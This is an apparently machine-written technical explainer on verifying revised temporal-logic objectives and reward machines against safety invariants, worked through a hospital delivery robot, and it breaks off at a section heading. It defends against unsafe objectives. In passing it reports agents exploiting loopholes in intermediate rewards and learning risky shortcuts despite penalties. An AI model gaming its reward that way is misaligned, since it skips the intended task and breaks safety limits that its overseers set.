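# Checking revised temporal-logic objectives and reward machines against safety invariants

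## Specifications, invariants, reward machines and environment models

Reinforcement learning trains an AI agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns to act in ways that increase them. Someone has to specify what the agent is rewarded for. If the task has several stages, or there are things the agent must not do along the way, engineers can write this specification as a formula of temporal logic, a logic for statements about what happens over time. They can also write it as a reward machine, a small automaton that reads a record of the run and outputs a reward at each step.

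People usually revise such objectives, and programs now revise them too. Some requirements must stay the same through every revision. For example, a hospital's delivery robot must always stay out of the sterile corridor. A safety invariant is a fixed requirement that something must never happen. Checking a revised objective against a safety invariant means finding out, before anyone trains or deploys an agent on the objective, whether it would lead the agent to break the invariant. The tools come from reinforcement learning and from model checking, the branch of computer science that tests mathematical models of systems against formal requirements.

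### Traces and temporal logic

Three atomic propositions, or yes-or-no facts, are enough to describe each moment of the hospital robot's work: it picks up medicine (p), it delivers the medicine (d), and it is in the sterile corridor (c). A trace is the sequence of sets of atomic propositions that hold at each moment of a run.

The robot loads medicine at the depot and has two ways to reach the ward. The service route takes 6 steps and produces this trace, where {} marks a moment at which none of the three facts holds:

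{p}, {}, {}, {}, {}, {}, {d}

The corridor route takes 3 steps and enters the corridor on the first of them. The corridor is one step long, and the run ends at delivery:

{p}, {c}, {}, {d}

Formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) consist of atomic propositions, the connectives "and", "or" and "not", and a few operators about time. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

| Operator | Reading | True at a given position of the trace when |
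| --- | --- | --- |
| G φ | always φ | φ is true there and at every later position |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true there or at some later position |
| X φ | next φ | φ is true at the following position |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true there or later, and φ is true at every position before that |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first position. Both of the robot's traces satisfy F d, but only the service trace satisfies the robot's safety invariant, G not-c. The formula (not-c) U d requires the robot to make a delivery and to stay out of the corridor until then, but does not restrict where it goes afterwards.

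Computer scientists first proposed LTL for concurrent programs, which may run forever, so its standard traces are infinite. De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* studies the logic over finite traces, which suit tasks that end. This version, LTLf, has the same syntax as LTL, and the differences in meaning all come from the last position. X φ requires a next position, so it is false at the end of the trace for every φ. Over infinite traces, G F d means that deliveries never stop coming. Over a finite trace, G F d and F G d both mean only that d holds at the last position. Moving a formula from one setting to the other can therefore change the task it specifies, even if the formula stays the same.

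### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

Leslie Lamport introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness" in 1977, for the idea that nothing bad happens and the idea that something good eventually does. The definitions that researchers still use come from Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a property as a set of infinite traces. It is a safety property if every trace outside the set goes wrong at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can put it right:

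if σ violates P, then some finite beginning of σ violates P no matter what follows it.

That finite beginning is called a bad prefix. The two moments {p}, {c} form a bad prefix for G not-c, because the robot has been in the corridor and nothing it does later can change that.

A liveness property, by contrast, is one that every finite trace can be extended to satisfy. F d is a standard example. However long the robot has gone without delivering, it may still deliver later, so an unfinished run cannot prove a violation. An infinite trace violates F d only if the robot never delivers.

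Many useful properties combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as their example, and (not-c) U d splits the same way, into a safety part (no corridor before delivery) and a liveness part (delivery happens). They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. When a task is revised, one formula often contains both parts, so an edit meant to change the liveness part can also change the safety part.

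A quick sufficient test for safety is to rewrite the formula so that "not" applies only to atomic propositions. If the remaining operators are all "and", "or", X and G, the formula expresses a safety property. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) builds this test into its grammar for safety formulas.

"Invariant" sometimes has a narrower sense than it does here. The lecture notes *Safety and Liveness Properties* define an invariant as a condition on single moments, which a system satisfies exactly when it is true in every state the system can reach. G not-c fits that definition. "After picking up medicine, the robot must not be in the lift at the next step" is also a safety property, but it falls outside the definition because it relates two moments. Here, "safety invariant" covers both kinds of property. The methods for them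 are nearly identical, because a small automaton can keep track of the earlier moment.

### The environment and the agent's policy

An LTL formula sorts traces into allowed and forbidden. The environment determines which traces can occur, and is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions available in each state, and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action. A labelling function assigns to each state the atomic propositions that hold in it, which turns a run through the states into a trace.

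The hospital model has nine states: the depot, five stretches of service passage, the corridor, a lobby beyond it, and the ward. The only choice is at the depot, between the service passage and the corridor, and every move succeeds with probability 1.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the general definition, which Goodall and colleagues use, it maps the whole history so far to a probability distribution over actions, so a policy may depend on the past and may choose at random. An agent in reinforcement learning tries to find a policy with the highest expected discounted return. "Discounted" means that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot's reward at step t has weight 0.9 to the power t − 1:

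return = r₁ + 0.9 r₂ + 0.81 r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ at the second, and so on. An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds.

### Reward machines

In a plain MDP, the reward for a step depends only on the state, the action and the next state. This is awkward for a task such as "bring coffee to the office", where the agent should be rewarded for reaching the office only if it fetched the coffee first. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward machines for such tasks, and also to show the agent the structure of the reward function. Learning algorithms treat this function as a black box, though a programmer wrote it and knows its structure, and an agent that can use that structure can learn faster.

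A reward machine in their definition has four parts:

- U, a finite set of machine states;
- u₀, the initial machine state;
- δᵤ, the transition function, which takes the current machine state and the set of propositions true at this step and returns the next machine state;
- δᵣ, the reward function, which fixes what the transition pays.

Their reward machine for the coffee task has four states. It stays in the first until the agent reaches the coffee, then moves to the second. When the agent then reaches the office, the machine gives a reward of 1 and moves to the third. The office contains fragile decorations, and if the agent steps on one before finishing the task, the machine moves to the fourth state, after which it never gives a reward.

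In the 2018 paper's "simple" machines, each pair of old and new machine states has one fixed reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, instead let a simple machine's reward depend on the current machine state and the propositions, and added terminal states that end the task. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) again bases the reward on the pair of machine states, and its tuple includes an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for unrecoverable failure.

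The hospital robot's machine takes the 2020 form, because entering the corridor costs something and yet leaves the machine in the state it was in. The machine pays 1 on delivery and charges 1 on entering the corridor:

| Machine state | Propositions at this step | Next machine state | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u₀, no medicine yet | p | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | c | u₀ | −1 |
| u₀ | neither p nor c | u₀ | 0 |
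| u₁, carrying medicine | d | u₂, delivered (terminal) | +1 |
| u₁ | c | u₁ | −1 |
| u₁ | neither d nor c | u₁ | 0 |

Step counting starts at the depot with the medicine loaded, so the machine is already in u₁. On the service route, the only reward is 1 at step 6. On the corridor route, the robot receives a reward of −1 at step 1 and 1 at step 3.

| Route | Calculation | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
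| Service, 6 steps | 0.9⁵ × 1 | 0.590 |
| Corridor, 3 steps | −1 + 0.9² × 1 | −0.190 |

The service route has a return of 0.590, compared with −0.190 for the corridor. A policy that takes the corridor with probability 0.1 at the depot has an expected return of 0.9 × 0.590 + 0.1 × (−0.190), or about 0.512, so any chance of taking the corridor lowers the return. The unique optimal policy therefore takes the service route and satisfies G not-c. Without the charge, the corridor would have the higher return, because the delivery alone is worth 0.81 by the corridor and 0.590 by the service route.

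A reward machine can encode a prohibition in other ways. The reward machine for the coffee task cuts off all future reward after a breakage. Alechina and Logan's lecture course *Reward Machines* gives a reward of minus infinity for breaking an invariant, which no delivery can offset. With a penalty of 1, whether an agent breaks the invariant depends on the other rewards available. In all these designs, the prohibition is part of the machine that people edit when they change the task. This is the reason to keep G not-c as a formula outside the machine and to test each new version of the machine against it.

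Reward machines can express every LTLf objective and some that LTLf cannot. Any LTLf formula converts to a finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. Alechina and Logan turn that automaton into a reward machine by giving a reward of 1 on reaching an accepting terminal state and minus infinity on reaching a rejecting one. In the worst case, the machine's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. De Giacomo and Vardi give "the trace has even length" as a property that a finite automaton can recognise but no LTLf formula can express. Because reward machines have finitely many states, they cannot keep an unbounded count, for instance of deliveries.

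A run also either satisfies a formula or doesn't, whereas a machine assigns it a number, and a policy with a high return may not have a high chance of satisfying the formula. Alechina and Logan state that an optimal policy for a converted machine satisfies the formula whenever that is possible, but this needs a caveat when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 for F d, and the robot can choose between a certain delivery at step 6, with an expected return of 0.590, and a gamble that delivers at step 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise strands it permanently, with an expected return of 0.9. The optimal policy takes the gamble and fails one time in ten, although the robot could have completed the task with certainty. Goodall and colleagues give this mismatch as a reason to use LTL mainly for safety constraints and an ordinary reward for the rest of the task.

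### Model checking as a search for a violation

Model checking, in its LTL form, settles whether every trace that a system can produce satisfies a given formula. There are usually infinitely many traces, so a program cannot try them one at a time. It looks for a single violating trace instead. Könighofer, in *Model Checking for LTL*, teaches the procedure in six steps:

1. Negate the formula.
2. Build an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the negation, which are the violations of the original.
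3. Turn the system into an automaton too.
4. Combine the two so that they run in step on the same trace.
5. Test whether the combination accepts any trace. If it accepts none, the system satisfies the formula.
6. If it does accept one, return that trace as a counterexample.

The combination is called the product, and each of its states pairs a state of the system with a state of the automaton. For general LTL, the automaton in step 2 is a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite trace if its run visits an accepting state infinitely often. A counterexample then consists of a finite opening followed by a loop that repeats forever. The loop is needed when the violation is a delivery that never comes.

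Safety properties are much simpler to check. Kupferman and Vardi (2010) explain in *Model Checking of Safety Properties* that, because every violation has a bad prefix, a checker can search for a reachable bad state instead of a loop, and the counterexample is a finite error trace. For G not-c, the automaton has two states, "clean" and "tripped". It stays in "clean" as long as c is false, moves to "tripped" the first time c is true, and never leaves.

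Combining it with the nine-state hospital gives 18 possible pairs, and the robot can reach 10 of them. Seven are clean: the depot, the five stretches of service passage, and the ward. The other three are tripped: the corridor, the lobby, and the ward. The ward appears twice because the pair also records how the robot got there. A search from (depot, clean) finds (corridor, tripped) after one step and returns {p}, {c} as the counterexample.

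The hospital as a whole therefore fails the check, because the corridor is open and the robot could drive into it. If the policy is fixed to "take the service route" and the search is repeated using only the moves that this policy makes, it reaches seven pairs, none of which violates the invariant, so the policy passes. Both searches use the same invariant and building but cover different sets of runs, which is one reason "safe" can have several meanings for a revised objective.

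The same construction works when the environment is an MDP, and safety then depends on how likely the agent is to reach a tripped state. The coin-flipping policy above reaches one with probability 0.1. If a policy must never trip the automaton, we can ignore the exact probabilities and check only which moves are possible, because any bad prefix the policy can produce has a probability above zero.

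Toro Icarte and colleagues observed in 2018 that an MDP with a reward machine is equivalent to an ordinary MDP whose states are pairs of an environment state and a machine state. The machine state records everything about the past that affects the reward, so standard algorithms apply and an optimal policy needs no further memory. Checking a reward machine against an invariant requires tracking the place, the machine state and the state of the invariant's automaton together. The corridor route then ends in (ward, u₂, tripped) and the service route in (ward, u₂, clean).

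The main difficulty with these checks is size. The automaton for an LTL formula can be exponentially larger than the formula, and real systems have far more than nine states. An automaton that recognises every bad prefix of a safety formula can even be doubly exponential. Kupferman and Vardi showed that, for the safety formulas people naturally write, the automaton only has to recognise at least one bad prefix of each violating trace, and such an automaton is no larger than the usual one. For an invariant as simple as G not-c, this problem does not arise, and the size of the environment model limits the check.

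### Why objectives get revised

The simplest reason to revise an objective is that the agent has a new task. In the office example from Toro Icarte et al. (2018), one agent has three tasks: bring coffee, patrol four marked locations in order, and bring both coffee and the mail. Each task has its own reward machine, and only the one for the first task has a clause about the decorations. If the agent moves from the first task to the second in the same office, its new objective does not penalize breaking them.

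Other revisions happen because the task as written is impossible. *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (2025) deals with robots that cannot meet one minor part of their temporal-logic goal, which makes the whole formula unsatisfiable. The planner relaxes the goal according to the user's stated preferences. Relaxing a goal allows more traces, and it matters which traces are added.

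Training can also fail when the only reward comes at the end of a long task, because an agent exploring at random may never find it. The obvious fix is to reward intermediate steps. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) set an agent to mine a diamond in a Minecraft-like world, which requires wood, stone and iron first. The agent made minimal progress when rewarded only for the diamond, but consistently completed the sequence with a reward machine that also rewarded the earlier stages. They also warn that hand-made intermediate rewards can contain loopholes, which an agent may exploit without doing the task.

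Their reward machines came from language models, the newest source of revisions. One model drafts the machine from a description in ordinary language, a second criticises the draft, and the two repeat this for a set number of rounds before training starts. Optionally, a person approves or corrects the result. For one comparison, they had models write machines for 1,000 tasks and used another language model to score them. At that volume, nobody is likely to read each machine closely enough to notice a missing penalty for the corridor.

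## What it can mean for a revised objective to be safe

When an engineer asks whether a rewritten reward machine for the hospital robot is safe to train on, "yes" could mean at least five things. Some are claims about traces and others are claims about policies, and a revision can satisfy one claim and fail another.

### Five claims

Let M be the environment model, I the safety invariant, φ the revised formula, and R the reward the agent will train on. If the revision is a reward machine, φ stands for the traces on which the machine reaches its success state. A policy keeps I if every trace it can produce in M satisfies I. It achieves φ if its traces satisfy φ with probability 1. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

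| Claim | With its quantifiers |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Every policy is safe | ∀ policy π in M: π keeps I |
| 2. Entailment | ∀ trace σ: if σ satisfies φ, then σ satisfies I |
| 3. Entailment in the model | ∀ trace σ that M can produce: if σ satisfies φ, then σ satisfies I |
| 4. Some successful policy is safe | ∃ policy π in M: π achieves φ and π keeps I |
| 5. Every optimal policy is safe | ∀ policy π in M: if π is optimal for R, then π keeps I |

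The claim that every policy is safe does not depend on the objective, so for the robot it is a claim about the building. A program can decide whether φ entails I from the two formulas, without a model of the building, by searching for a trace that satisfies φ and violates I.

### Which claims imply which

If every policy is safe, then every optimal policy is safe. Entailment in the model also follows, because any trace that M can produce comes from some policy, and every policy keeps I. The trace therefore satisfies I whether or not it satisfies φ.

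Entailment over all traces implies entailment in the model, because all traces include the ones M can produce. Entailment in the model then implies that some successful policy is safe, provided that some policy achieves φ. Without that condition, entailment in the model can hold vacuously. For example, no trace in the hospital satisfies a revision that requires delivery within two steps. No trace there can therefore satisfy the revision and violate the invariant, so the revision passes the check even though the robot cannot do the task.

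If every optimal policy is safe, then some successful policy is safe, as long as an optimal policy exists and achieves φ. An optimal policy usually exists, and always does with finitely many states and actions, finite rewards and a discount factor below 1. Whether it achieves φ depends on how the reward relates to the formula. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) calls a translation from formulas to rewards "optimality-preserving" if every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. Translations to discounted rewards can lack this property, as the example of the robot gambling on a fast delivery showed.

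Apart from these implications and their combinations, the claims are independent. In particular, entailment does not make every optimal policy safe, because an optimal policy may have a nonzero probability of failing φ.

### Four versions of the hospital task

The bare task, "pick up, then deliver", is the formula

F (p and X F d)

The formula does not contain the proposition c, so adding c at any moment to a trace that satisfies the formula gives another trace that satisfies it. Entailment therefore fails, and the corridor trace {p}, {c}, {}, {d} is a witness. It fails for the same reason for every satisfiable revision that omits c. The hospital can produce the corridor trace, so entailment in the model fails as well. But the service route completes the task without using the corridor, so some successful policy is safe.

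The table compares the bare task with three variants. In each case the robot receives a reward of 1 on success, and in the second row it also receives a penalty of 1 for entering the corridor.

| Objective | Every policy is safe | Entailment | Entailment in the model | Some successful policy is safe | Every optimal policy is safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up, then deliver | no | no | no | yes | no |
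| The same, with the corridor charge | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| (not-c) U d | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Pick up, then deliver, and G not-c | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The corridor charge changes only the last column. The corridor trace is still possible and still counts as a success, but the charge makes it unattractive.

The formula (not-c) U d does not entail the invariant because a run can deliver first, which satisfies the formula, and enter the corridor afterwards. The hospital model has no such runs because every run ends at delivery. If someone extended the model so that the robot could drive home through the corridor, the same formula would no longer entail the invariant in the model either.

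Locking the corridor door would make every policy safe, so the answer would become yes for all four objectives in every column except entailment. Entailment would still fail for the first three, because it does not depend on the building.

### Why one safe policy is not enough

*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) separates two problems about an MDP. Verification means showing that every policy meets a requirement, and strategy synthesis means finding one policy that does. The PRISM model checker, which the paper describes, can compute the lowest and highest probability of a property over all policies. For G not-c in the hospital, the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Not every policy is safe, because that would require the lowest to be 1. But at least one successful policy is safe, because the highest probability of both delivering and staying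 out of the corridor is 1.

An engineer who could install the policy that synthesis finds would need nothing more. But in reinforcement learning, the agent learns its own policy from the reward. On the bare task, the corridor yields more reward, so an agent that learns well will take it even though a safe route exists.

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) show this in a simulation in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A drone had to deliver a package past some buildings, and on each move there was a 5% chance that wind would push it off course. Although the reward included a penalty for crashing and a longer way round was available, the agent learned the shortest and narrowest path, which had a relatively high risk of hitting a building. It took the long way round only when a separate mechanism blocked every action with any risk, and it then earned a lower final reward.

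Checking that at least one successful policy is safe is still a useful first filter. If no successful policy is safe, the task and the invariant conflict, and no choice of rewards will make the agent satisfy both.

The relevant policies for a prediction about training are those the reward favours. Rational verification applies a similar idea to systems of several interacting agents. It tests a temporal-logic property only on behaviour that can arise when the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could do better by changing its own strategy alone (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, 2022). With a single agent, an equilibrium is an optimal strategy. *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (2018) distinguishes between a formula holding on some equilibrium and holding on all of them. A fixed safety invariant must hold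 on all of them, because several policies may be equally good and nobody can be sure which one training will produce.

Another option is to train the policy first and then examine it. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), the most mature tools check one decision at a time by searching a set of inputs for one on which the trained policy picks an unsafe action. This can catch a bad policy before deployment, but only after someone has spent resources training it, and an agent that trained in the real world may already have done damage.

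### Checking the reward function itself

It is also possible to verify the reward function and leave the agent's behaviour aside. In *MoVEMo* (2018), Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg describe a method with four steps:

1. The designer writes the reward function as a network of state machines, usually one for each goal.
2. The designer states requirements on the rewards, and the model checker UPPAAL tests them. If one fails, UPPAAL returns a counterexample and the designer corrects the machines.
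3. A translator turns the verified machines into a monitor, a small program that runs alongside the agent and pays the rewards.
4. The monitor records which of its states the agent visits.

For the second step, the designer also models each signal that the reward depends on, such as the car's speed, as a simple automaton that can output any value in a fixed range, so UPPAAL covers every combination of values. Each requirement has the form "in every state on every path, if this condition holds, the reward is in this range".

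Their case study was a simulated racing car that learned to steer, accelerate and brake. The goals were to stay in the middle of the lane, hold 100 km/h on straights, and avoid damage, other cars and getting stuck. The model had six automata with 21 states in total. One requirement was that the speed reward is negative when the car is on a straight and more than 10 km/h too slow. Another was that the total reward is positive when the car is central, undamaged and close to its target speed. As printed, the formula for this second requirement also requires the car to be more than 10 km/h too slow, which contradicts being close to the target speed. This is probably a slip, but a requirement with an impossible condition passes any check. The checks helped them find mistakes in their reward functions before training.

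They compared the verified reward function with an existing hand-written one, averaging over 100 training runs that each ended when the car had completed 20 laps:

| | Hand-written, no opponents | Verified, no opponents | Hand-written, with opponents | Verified, with opponents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours to finish | 3.4 | 2.1 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| Time in the centre of the road | 60.9% | 83.6% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
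| Time stuck | 5.3% | 4.6% | 29.7% | 37.2% |

The car learned faster with the verified reward function and kept to the centre more. With opponents on the track it also spent more time stuck, although the function penalised getting stuck. The verification was sound, but it covered only how much reward the car would receive in a given situation, not how often the car would get into that situation.

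MoVEMo therefore establishes none of the five claims. Its requirements are about rewards, and UPPAAL checks them without a model of how the agent's actions change the signals. In the hospital robot example, suppose the requirement is that entering the corridor always earns a negative reward. A reward machine with a penalty of 0.1 for entering passes. The corridor route is then worth −0.1 + 0.81 = 0.71, more than the service route's 0.590, so the only optimal policy sends the robot through the corridor.

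Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, prove a stronger guarantee of this type. They build monitors automatically from formulas in a version of LTLf whose truth values range from 0 to 1, and prove that the value the monitor stores for the reward always equals the formula's value on the trace. If the agent violates a safety formula, the monitor gives a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the run. This rule would steer the robot away from the corridor route, but not from every risky one. Suppose the fixed reward is zero, and a third route delivers at step 3 but enters the corridor one time in ten. Its expected return is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the optimal policy takes it.

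### Safety for every policy

If every policy were safe, revisions would not need checking, because safety would not depend on the objective. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) gives a version of this condition for AI agents that work out their plans as they run. A safety envelope is a set of safe states, and an agent satisfies it if every state reachable under any policy the agent might generate is in the set. Foster warns that proving this directly may be intractable, or possible only vacuously. More basically, the condition is usually false. It fails for the hospital because the corridor is open, and most useful agents have some action that would break an invariant if they took it at the wrong moment.

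Foster's answer is to enforce the invariant from outside the agent, with a small trusted mechanism that stops any unsafe action the agent proposes. Könighofer and colleagues call such a mechanism a shield when it comes from a formal model of the environment. To compute a shield that gives an absolute guarantee, a program first marks every state that breaks the invariant. It then marks every state from which each available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no new states to mark. In the remaining states, the shield allows only actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

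In the hospital, the shield blocks only one action, turning into the corridor at the depot. Every remaining policy is safe, and so is every future revision of the task, as long as the shield and the model stay correct. If the service passage were closed, the program would mark the depot too, and no shield would exist.

The MoVEMo paper names a safety envelope as future work, and three of its five authors later built one, WiseML. *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues, reports tests of WiseML in 150 randomly generated grid worlds, where an agent had to cross two rooms without stepping into water. Monitors checked each action the agent proposed and blocked any that would violate an invariant. The agent with monitors never stepped into water. Among training runs that converged, an agent using the same algorithm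 without monitors stepped into water about 2,700 to 8,300 times per run on average, depending on grid size, and in one plotted example it kept doing so long after it had converged. The researchers used the monitors only during training. Their result also assumes that the agent's perception is correct, because a monitor cannot block a step into water that the agent's sensors have missed.

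## Comparing two temporal-logic formulas by the traces they allow

Of the five claims, entailment is the easiest to check early because it needs only the formulas. When one formula replaces another, a program can also perform differential verification, which means working out exactly which traces the edit newly allows and which it newly forbids.

### Finding the added and removed traces

Take this as the hospital robot's current formula:

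F (p and F d) and G not-c

The robot must pick up medicine, deliver it, and never enter the corridor. The task part omits the X operator used in the earlier version. This omission would matter only if a pickup and a delivery could happen at the same moment. The examples below assume that at most one of p, c and d holds at a time, since the depot, the corridor and the ward are different places.

Over finite traces, the comparison has five steps:

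1. Translate the old formula, the new formula and the negated invariant into deterministic finite automata (DFAs). A DFA is in exactly one state at each moment, and it accepts a trace if it finishes in an accepting state.
2. Run the old and new automata in step on the same trace, as a product.
3. For "new but not old", mark every pair of states in which the new automaton accepts and the old one does not. For "old but not new", mark the opposite pairs.
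4. Search for a path to a marked pair. The moments along the path form a witness trace. If no marked pair is reachable, that set of traces is empty.
5. Add the automaton for the negated invariant to the "new but not old" product and search again. Any trace that this search finds is a harmful addition, which the edit newly allows and which breaks the invariant.

Step 3 requires deterministic automata. A trace leads a DFA to only one state, so if that state is not accepting, the formula is false on the trace. The Büchi automata for infinite traces are generally not deterministic, so a program instead builds one automaton for the formula "new and not old" and searches it for a loop, as in ordinary model checking.

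The two searches in step 4 have four possible outcomes. If both sets are empty, the formulas are equivalent. If only "new but not old" is empty, the edit strengthened the formula, and if only "old but not new" is empty, the edit weakened it. If neither is empty, the edit added some traces and removed others. *A Manifesto for Semantic Model Differencing* (Maoz, Ringert and Rumpe, 2014) proposed the same four-way comparison for software models of any kind.

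### Two revisions of the robot's formula

Suppose someone decides that the corridor is off limits only until the robot has its medicine, and replaces G not-c with (not-c) U p:

F (p and F d) and ((not-c) U p)

The old automaton has four states: "waiting" for medicine, "loaded", "done", and "dead", which it enters when the robot drives into the corridor and never leaves. The new automaton has the same four states but goes to "dead" only if the corridor comes before the pickup. Of the 16 possible pairs, a trace can reach six:

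| Old automaton | New automaton | A trace that leads there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| waiting | waiting | {} |
| loaded | loaded | {p} |
| done | done | {p}, {d} |
| dead | dead | {c} |
| dead | loaded | {p}, {c} |
| dead | done | {p}, {c}, {d} |

In the last row the new automaton accepts and the old one does not, so the trace {p}, {c}, {d} is a witness. No row has the old automaton in "done" and the new one in a different state, so the edit removed no traces and is a weakening. The old automaton is "dead" exactly when the robot has been in the corridor, so every trace the edit added breaks the invariant.

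Now suppose someone shortens the task part instead, on the grounds that a delivery presupposes a pickup:

F d and G not-c

The shortest addition is {d}, a delivery with no pickup before it. This edit also removes no traces, so it is another weakening. But step 5 yields no harmful addition, because the new formula still contains G not-c.

The order of the steps matters when a single edit has both kinds of effect. If someone reduces the whole formula to F d, the shortest added trace is still {d}, and a reviewer who saw only that trace might approve the edit. The search in step 5 skips it and returns a trace such as {c}, {d}.

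The "old but not new" search cannot find a harmful addition, but it can expose a formula that no trace satisfies. Such a formula entails every invariant. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a formula meaning "this holds at every other step". The formula is sensible over infinite traces, but over finite traces it always requires one more step, so no trace satisfies it. If a program added this formula to the robot's task, the entailment check would pass and step 5 would find nothing, but the "old but not new" search would return an ordinary delivery such as {p}, {d}.

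### What the comparison costs

Entailment between LTL formulas is a special case of model checking, in which the system can produce every trace. LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, as Íncer Romeo, Lohstroh and colleagues (2018) note in *A Metric for Linear Temporal Logic*, so the memory it needs grows at most polynomially with input size, although known algorithms can take exponential time.

Building a DFA can take much more computation. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the construction for LTLf as 2EXPTIME-complete in the worst case, so both the time and the automaton's size can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length. A doubly exponential function such as 2^(2^n) reaches about 4 billion at n = 5. The remaining steps, complementing and intersecting the DFAs, take time polynomial in their size, according to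 *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023).

For task formulas, the worst case is mostly theoretical. *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* (2020) cites evidence that the doubly exponential growth tends not to occur in practice. Li and colleagues observe that practical specifications are often large conjunctions of small formulas, and a program can translate each small formula separately and merge equivalent states before combining the results. In the robot's formula, the task part needs three states and G not-c needs two. Their product has six, and merging the three in which the robot has been in the corridor leaves the four used above. Algorithms that count the traces satisfying a formula also have a running time doubly exponential in the formula's length, but Torfah and Zimmermann (2014) note in *The Complexity of Counting Models of Linear-time Temporal Logic*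 that specifications are typically small, while models are large.

A program can also avoid building whole automata. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, first try a pool of short traces, which settles most of their comparisons. If no trace in the pool separates the formulas, they use formula progression, which rewrites both formulas after each moment into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. For example, suppose the formulas are (not-c) U d and F d. After {c}, the first becomes "false", because the robot entered the corridor before delivering, and the second is still F d. After {d}, the second becomes "true", so {c}, {d} is a witness. It is a shortest one because the search is breadth-first. In the worst case this search visits doubly exponentially many pairs of formulas, but it builds only the pairs it reaches and stops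 at the first difference.

Free software can make the same comparison for LTL. *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot* (Duret-Lutz, 2026) describes a web page where a user enters two formulas and gets back traces that distinguish them, if any exist. Comparing the text of the formulas is not enough, because formulas that look different can be equivalent, as (a U b) U a and b U a are in an example from Spot's documentation.

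### Witnesses that the environment rules out

So far the search has covered every conceivable trace, but neither of the hospital's two routes produces {p}, {c}, {d}, because the robot has to cross the lobby between the corridor and the ward.

That does not clear the first revision. To find out whether any feasible trace separates two formulas, Roy and Huang's program tracks the environment's state alongside the two progressed formulas and follows only the steps that the environment allows. In the hospital, this search would skip {p}, {c}, {d} and return {p}, {c}, {}, {d}, the actual corridor route. If someone locked the corridor door, only the service route would remain, and the search would find no difference because both formulas allow that route.

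The second revision makes no difference in the hospital, even with the door open, because every run starts with a pickup and so {d} cannot occur on its own. Roy and Huang found the same pattern in Taxi, a standard test environment where an agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination. "Eventually deliver" and "eventually pick up and then deliver" agree on every trace that Taxi can produce.

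These conclusions need an exhaustive search. Roy and Huang also measured how well random testing works, using runs in which a shortcut had left their program with a wrong formula. There were 135 such runs in simulated environments. Comparing the wrong formula with the right one on 60 random traces exposed the mistake in 3 of the 135 runs, and 300 traces exposed it in 21. Where the mistake went unnoticed, the two formulas disagreed on an estimated 0.2% of random traces at most. Passing 60 tests shows, with 95% confidence, only that the formulas disagree on less than about 5% of traces drawn in the same way. An agent trained to maximise reward does not choose its actions at random, and it may settle on a trace that random actions almost never produce.

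### When a revision inherits the old result

If the new formula entails the old one, every trace that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the old. So if the old formula entails the invariant, the new one does too, and there is no need to rerun the check against the invariant.

Some edits visibly qualify. Joining a further requirement to a formula with "and" can only remove traces. In other cases an empty "new but not old" search supplies the proof. Suppose the robot must now go back for a second load after its delivery:

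F (p and F (d and F p)) and G not-c

The new formula allows no trace that the old one forbade, and it no longer allows the trace {p}, {d}. The result for the old formula therefore also holds for the new one. The same rule works for entailment in a model, as long as both entailments refer to the same model.

If the old formula entails the invariant but the edit is not a strengthening, only the additions need checking, because no old trace can be a violation. Step 5 then finds exactly the violations that a direct entailment check of the new formula would find. The two checks can differ when the old formula was already unsafe. Suppose the old formula is F (p and F d), with no corridor clause, and someone adds (not-c) U p. The edit adds no traces, so step 5 finds nothing, but the trace {p}, {c}, {d} violates the invariant and satisfies both versions. An empty result in step 5 means only that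 the edit added no violations, so someone still has to check the first version in full.

The rule holds for sets of traces, but not for an agent that maximises expected reward. Such an agent can become less safe under a stricter formula.

### Showing people the differences

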